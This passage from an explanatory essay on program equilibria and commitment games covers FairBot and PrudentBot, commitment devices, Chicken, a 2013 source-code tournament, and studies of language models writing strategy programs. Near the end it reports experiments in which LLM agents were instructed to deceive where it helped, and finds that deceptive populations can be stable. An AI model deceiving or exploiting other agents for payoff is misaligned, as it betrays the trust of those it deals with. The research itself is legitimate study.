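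The equilibria use the exact-copy method. Bill and Rose pick a target, such as Rose always cooperating while Bill cooperates half the time. Each submits a program that plays its part if the other player's program has the expected text, and defects otherwise. With this target, Bill averages 2.5 and Rose averages 1, the same as she would get from mutual defection. They could also pick full cooperation or any target in between.

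Mutual defection is also on the list, because no program can get more than 1 from a defector. The theorem shows which outcomes two well-matched programs could sustain, but it gives Bill no reason to expect Rose to aim for the same outcome he does.

### Committing to respond to a commitment

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) prove a more general result in *A commitment folk theorem* that doesn't need computer programs. Their players choose *commitment devices*, which could be lawyers, contracts or newspaper advertisements. Each device responds to the other player's device, not to the act that results from it.

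Two retailers might each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. If "price" means what the competitor finally charges, no pair of prices keeps both promises, because each would have to be $50 below the other. If it means the competitor's advertised price, both charge $450.

Kalai and colleagues also require devices to be *voluntary*. Each player can play the original game without committing to anything, and the other's device can't detect which act such a player has picked. In their example, a divorcing couple can each be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive toward everyone else. With the running payoffs, the spouse in each row gets:

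| | Other hires a flexible lawyer | Other hires a tough lawyer | Other cooperates without a lawyer | Other is aggressive without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperates without a lawyer** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Aggressive without a lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice in every column, and better in the first. Two aggressive spouses without lawyers are still in equilibrium, since a spouse who is the only one to hire neither gains nor loses by it. But a spouse who thinks the other might hire a flexible lawyer should hire one too.

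The example works because there is only one kind of flexible lawyer. If two firms offered flexible lawyers who cooperated only with colleagues from their own firm, the spouses could hire from different firms and still end up with 1.

The general theorem is that every two-player game has a single set of voluntary devices whose equilibria produce all the individually rational payoffs, including those that require the players to randomize together. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the difference that randomizing together makes with a game called fight-or-relinquish. If both players fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. Players who randomize independently and have equal average payoffs can get at most 3.125 each, by fighting 62.5% of the time. If a fair coin decided which of them fought, they would average 5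 each.

The devices can supply the coin. In a simple version, each player picks 0 or 1 at random and builds it into the device. Bill fights if the numbers match, and Rose fights if they differ. Neither can bias the result as long as the other's number is random. (As Critch and colleagues point out, Tennenholtz lets programs randomize while they run, whereas Kalai and colleagues have the players randomize when they choose their devices.)

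Kalai and colleagues call their commitment devices mathematical constructs and leave open which of them are natural in real life. They show that suitable commitments exist, but the players still have to pick matching ones.

### When a mismatch costs little

Bill may not need much assurance about Rose's choice. In the example used for Franssen's objection, a constrained maximizer could be exploited, so Bill needed to think Rose was more than one third likely to become one too. FairBot lowers this requirement because the proof-based version gets 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If Rose will submit either FairBot or a defector, Bill does better with FairBot if there is any chance that she will submit it too. The simulation-based version loses a little to defectors. With ε at 0.01, it is the better choice if she is more than about 1% likely to submit the same program.

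Unconditional cooperators complicate this, since a defector gets 3 against them while FairBot gets only 2. But PrudentBot also gets 3 against them. It does as well as a defector against unconditional defectors, and better than a defector against FairBot and copies of PrudentBot.

Glass (2026) generalises the argument in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. A strategy is *weakly dominated* if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. A player who thinks he has some chance of facing each strategy on the list will never choose a weakly dominated one, because the alternative has a higher expected payoff. So if PrudentBot is available and Bill has any doubt about what he will face, he should not submit a defector, even though mutual defection is an equilibrium.

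This depends on what is on the list, because no program does best against every possible opponent. Rose could submit a program that cooperates only with the text of an unconditional defector, and Bill would then wish he had submitted that text. He can reasonably ignore this possibility, but only because he knows something about Rose.

Bill and Rose also don't have to settle on the same design. Oesterheld proves that FairBots of the two kinds cooperate with each other. Suppose Bill submits the proof-based version and Rose the simulation-based one:

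1. If there is a proof that Rose's program cooperates, Bill's program cooperates. This follows from its instructions.
2. If Bill's program cooperates, so does Rose's, because it either cooperates outright or copies his.
3. So if there is a proof that Rose's program cooperates, it cooperates.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof. Bill's program finds it, and both cooperate.

Both also cooperate with the program that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". PrudentBot needs an adjustment because the simulation-based FairBot cooperates with a defector with probability ε, so it fails a test that requires it to always defect against one. Oesterheld's PrudentBot accepts any opponent that provably defects against a defector with at least a chosen probability. It cooperates with the simulation-based FairBot if this threshold is no higher than 1 − ε. If ε is 0.01, a threshold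 of 0.99 leads to mutual cooperation, but at 0.995 PrudentBot defects and FairBot almost always does too.

The exact-copy program is compatible with none of these, but two designers who had never met could each submit any of the others, with suitable settings, and exchange their caps. This answers much of the objection, at least for the Prisoner's Dilemma on equal terms.

### When there is more than one acceptable deal

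The problem returns when the terms can be unequal. Suppose Bill can insist on a better deal by submitting a program that cooperates 60% of the time if Rose's program always cooperates, and otherwise defects. Or he can accept either deal by submitting a program that cooperates fully if Rose's program does the same, or if Rose insists on the 60% deal for herself. Rose has the same two options.

| | Rose accepts | Rose insists |
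|---|---|---|
| **Bill accepts** | 2, 2 | 1.2, 2.4 |
| **Bill insists** | 2.4, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

Bill should insist if he expects Rose to accept, and accept if he expects her to insist. With these options, equal terms are not an equilibrium, because either player would do better by insisting. In one equilibrium, each insists two thirds of the time, so both insist in 44% of cases and each averages only 1.47.

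FairBot helps here because it defects against programs that demand unequal terms. If Bill's program cooperates only 60% of the time, FairBot can't prove that it cooperates, so FairBot defects and Bill gets 1. If he expects Rose to submit FairBot, he should therefore offer equal terms. If he insists on unequal terms anyway, Rose gets 1 instead of the 1.2 she would have got by accepting them.

But "equal terms" has an obvious meaning only because the running example treats the players alike. If Bill valued Rose's cap at 5 and she valued his at 2, they could disagree about whether a straight swap was fair. They might also not know each other's values. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory of commitment games to players with private information and proves a folk theorem for them. In some of its examples, conditional disclosure allows an efficient result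 and unconditional disclosure does not. The players still have many equilibria to choose from.

In fight-or-relinquish, any division of the 10 that gives each player at least 2 is acceptable. If Bill's program fights unless he gets 7 and Rose's fights unless she gets 7, both fight and get 2 each. Neither is exploited, but together they lose 6 of the 10.

### Chicken, and the cost of reading

FairBot's safety depends on a feature of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is that defecting is the best reply to a defector. In the game of *Chicken*, it is the worst. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Swapping the two lowest payoffs of the running example gives a game of this kind:

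| | Rose yields | Rose insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Bill insists** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A version of FairBot for this game yields if it finds a proof that the other program yields, and otherwise insists. Two such programs get 2 each. But against a program that always insists, FairBot gets 0, while a program that always yields gets 1. If Rose might submit either FairBot or a program that always insists, always yielding is the safer choice for Bill, but it gives Rose a reason to insist.

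The order of commitment therefore matters. If Bill displays an always-insist program before Rose chooses hers, her best response is to yield, and he gets 3. If she displays FairBot first, his best response is to yield, and they get 2 each. When both players can gain by going first, both may rush to insist, in which case they crash. Kalai and colleagues credit Thomas Schelling's work of the 1950s with the observation that players can gain by committing themselves.

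Being able to read the other program can also be a disadvantage. Suppose Rose's program reads Bill's and then makes the best reply, and Bill knows this. He submits a program that always insists, so hers yields and she gets 1. If neither program could read the other, they would be playing ordinary Chicken. In its symmetric equilibrium, each player insists half the time and gets 1.5 on average. Rose would therefore give up as much as half a point to make her program unable to read his. If instead Bill's program were the only one that could read the other and make the best reply, she could insist and get 3.

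Reading does this harm only when combined with straightforward maximizing. A program that treats Bill's text as fixed and chooses the best response to it gives him good reason to submit a program that won't give way. FairBot also reads his text, but it doesn't reward him for insisting. Rose's difficulty is that refusing to give way benefits her only if Bill takes her refusal into account before he chooses.

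Gauthier's test allowed an agent to keep an assurance but usually not to carry out a threat that had failed. A program that runs as submitted carries out threats as reliably as it keeps assurances, so solving the compliance problem for promises also solves it for extortion. In Parfit's story, the drug protected the man because the robber saw him take it and could still change his plans. If the robber had already set a machine to kill the children unless the safe was opened, taking the drug would have been a disaster.

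### A tournament with visible source code

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports what people submitted to a 2013 contest on the internet forum LessWrong. Each of the 21 programs received its opponent's source code and played one round against every other program. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored the source code and chose at random whether to cooperate or defect. The winner defected about 80% of the time.

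Luck strongly affected this result. Three entries that all simply cooperated every time scored 24, 28 and 26. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, the original winner fell to third place with an average of 34.95. The new leader, at 37.08, cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators and defected against everyone else. It also waited nine seconds before answering, so that any program that ran it twice might exceed the time limit.

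The program that came second in the reruns, at 36.15, looked to other participants like a plain defector. Its author explained that it was meant to copy what its opponent did in a simulation, after a check to exclude programs that didn't simulate their opponents properly. He had expected many similar entries and much mutual cooperation. Instead, the program had no partners and defected against everybody. The objection predicts this mismatch, though it did the author little harm, since his program scored about as well as a defector would have.

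The contest is weak evidence about how players choose when they care only about their own payoffs. It rewarded the highest rank, so players could gain by lowering a rival's score. Each pair played only one round, which gave erratic programs a better chance of coming first. The programs were also difficult to write. One participant observed that the people who tried hardest had prepared for sophisticated opponents but met mostly simple ones.

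### Language models that write and read programs

Language models make it easier to write and interpret programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well twelve models could interpret 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked the models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. With comments removed and the programs' names disguised, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, its accuracy was 84%. The models did worse on programs that used chance.

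Predicting how a program treats unconditional cooperators is useful, but it isn't enough for a model to find a partner. A program that defects against them may be a PrudentBot, which can still cooperate with conditional cooperators, and one that cooperates with them may defect against everyone else. The model would have to predict how a program treats the model's own program, and the two programs may be reading each other.

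Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code. After the programs played ten rounds, each agent saw the results and the other agent's code, and could rewrite its own program. Each of ten independent runs repeated this process ten times. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2.

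The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first of the ten stages, and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to each other, but they did so by rewriting their programs between stages. A judging model classified only 9.9% of their later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit for tat, which don't need to read the opponent's code.

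Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate which kind of agent would spread in a population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximizers took over. The results are encouraging about cooperation in repeated games, but they provide little evidence about single encounters, because tit for tat can sustain cooperation when games repeat, even between programs that never read each other.

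In Glass's game, each strategy is a short document in ordinary English rather than code. One player, the dictator, has an endowment of 60 and either splits it equally with the recipient or keeps it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's document implies. Each strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself. Glass gives each additional unit of money less value, so that the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma when two players each take both roles.

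The model made 81 decisions for nine strategies, and two other models agreed with 79 and 78 of them. A strategy called Mirror, which shares if and only if the recipient would share with it, came first with 59.1 points. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4. Mirror's rule is circular when it meets itself, because both sharing and both taking would satisfy it. The model chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge rather than to anything in the documents. The payoffs also favoured sharing more than those in the running example do, since the recipient gained about five times what the giver lost, rather than twice.

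Two of the conditional strategies did not fit together. One, which Glass calls the cooperation coalition, punishes defectors and anyone who is generous to them, including unconditional cooperators. The other, Chivalry, treats each recipient as that recipient would treat an unconditional cooperator. The two therefore take from each other, the coalition because Chivalry is too generous, and Chivalry because the coalition takes from unconditional cooperators. Each would share with partners who followed its own norm.

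Glass simulated how a population of authors might shift towards the more successful strategies, starting from 2,000 random mixtures. In 79.6% of cases, the coalition survived and Chivalry almost disappeared, along with the unconditional cooperators. In the other 20.4%, Chivalry survived, the coalition almost disappeared, and unconditional cooperators made up about a sixth of the population. Chivalry prevailed only when it began with a clear lead, because the coalition took from more of the other strategies early on and grew faster.
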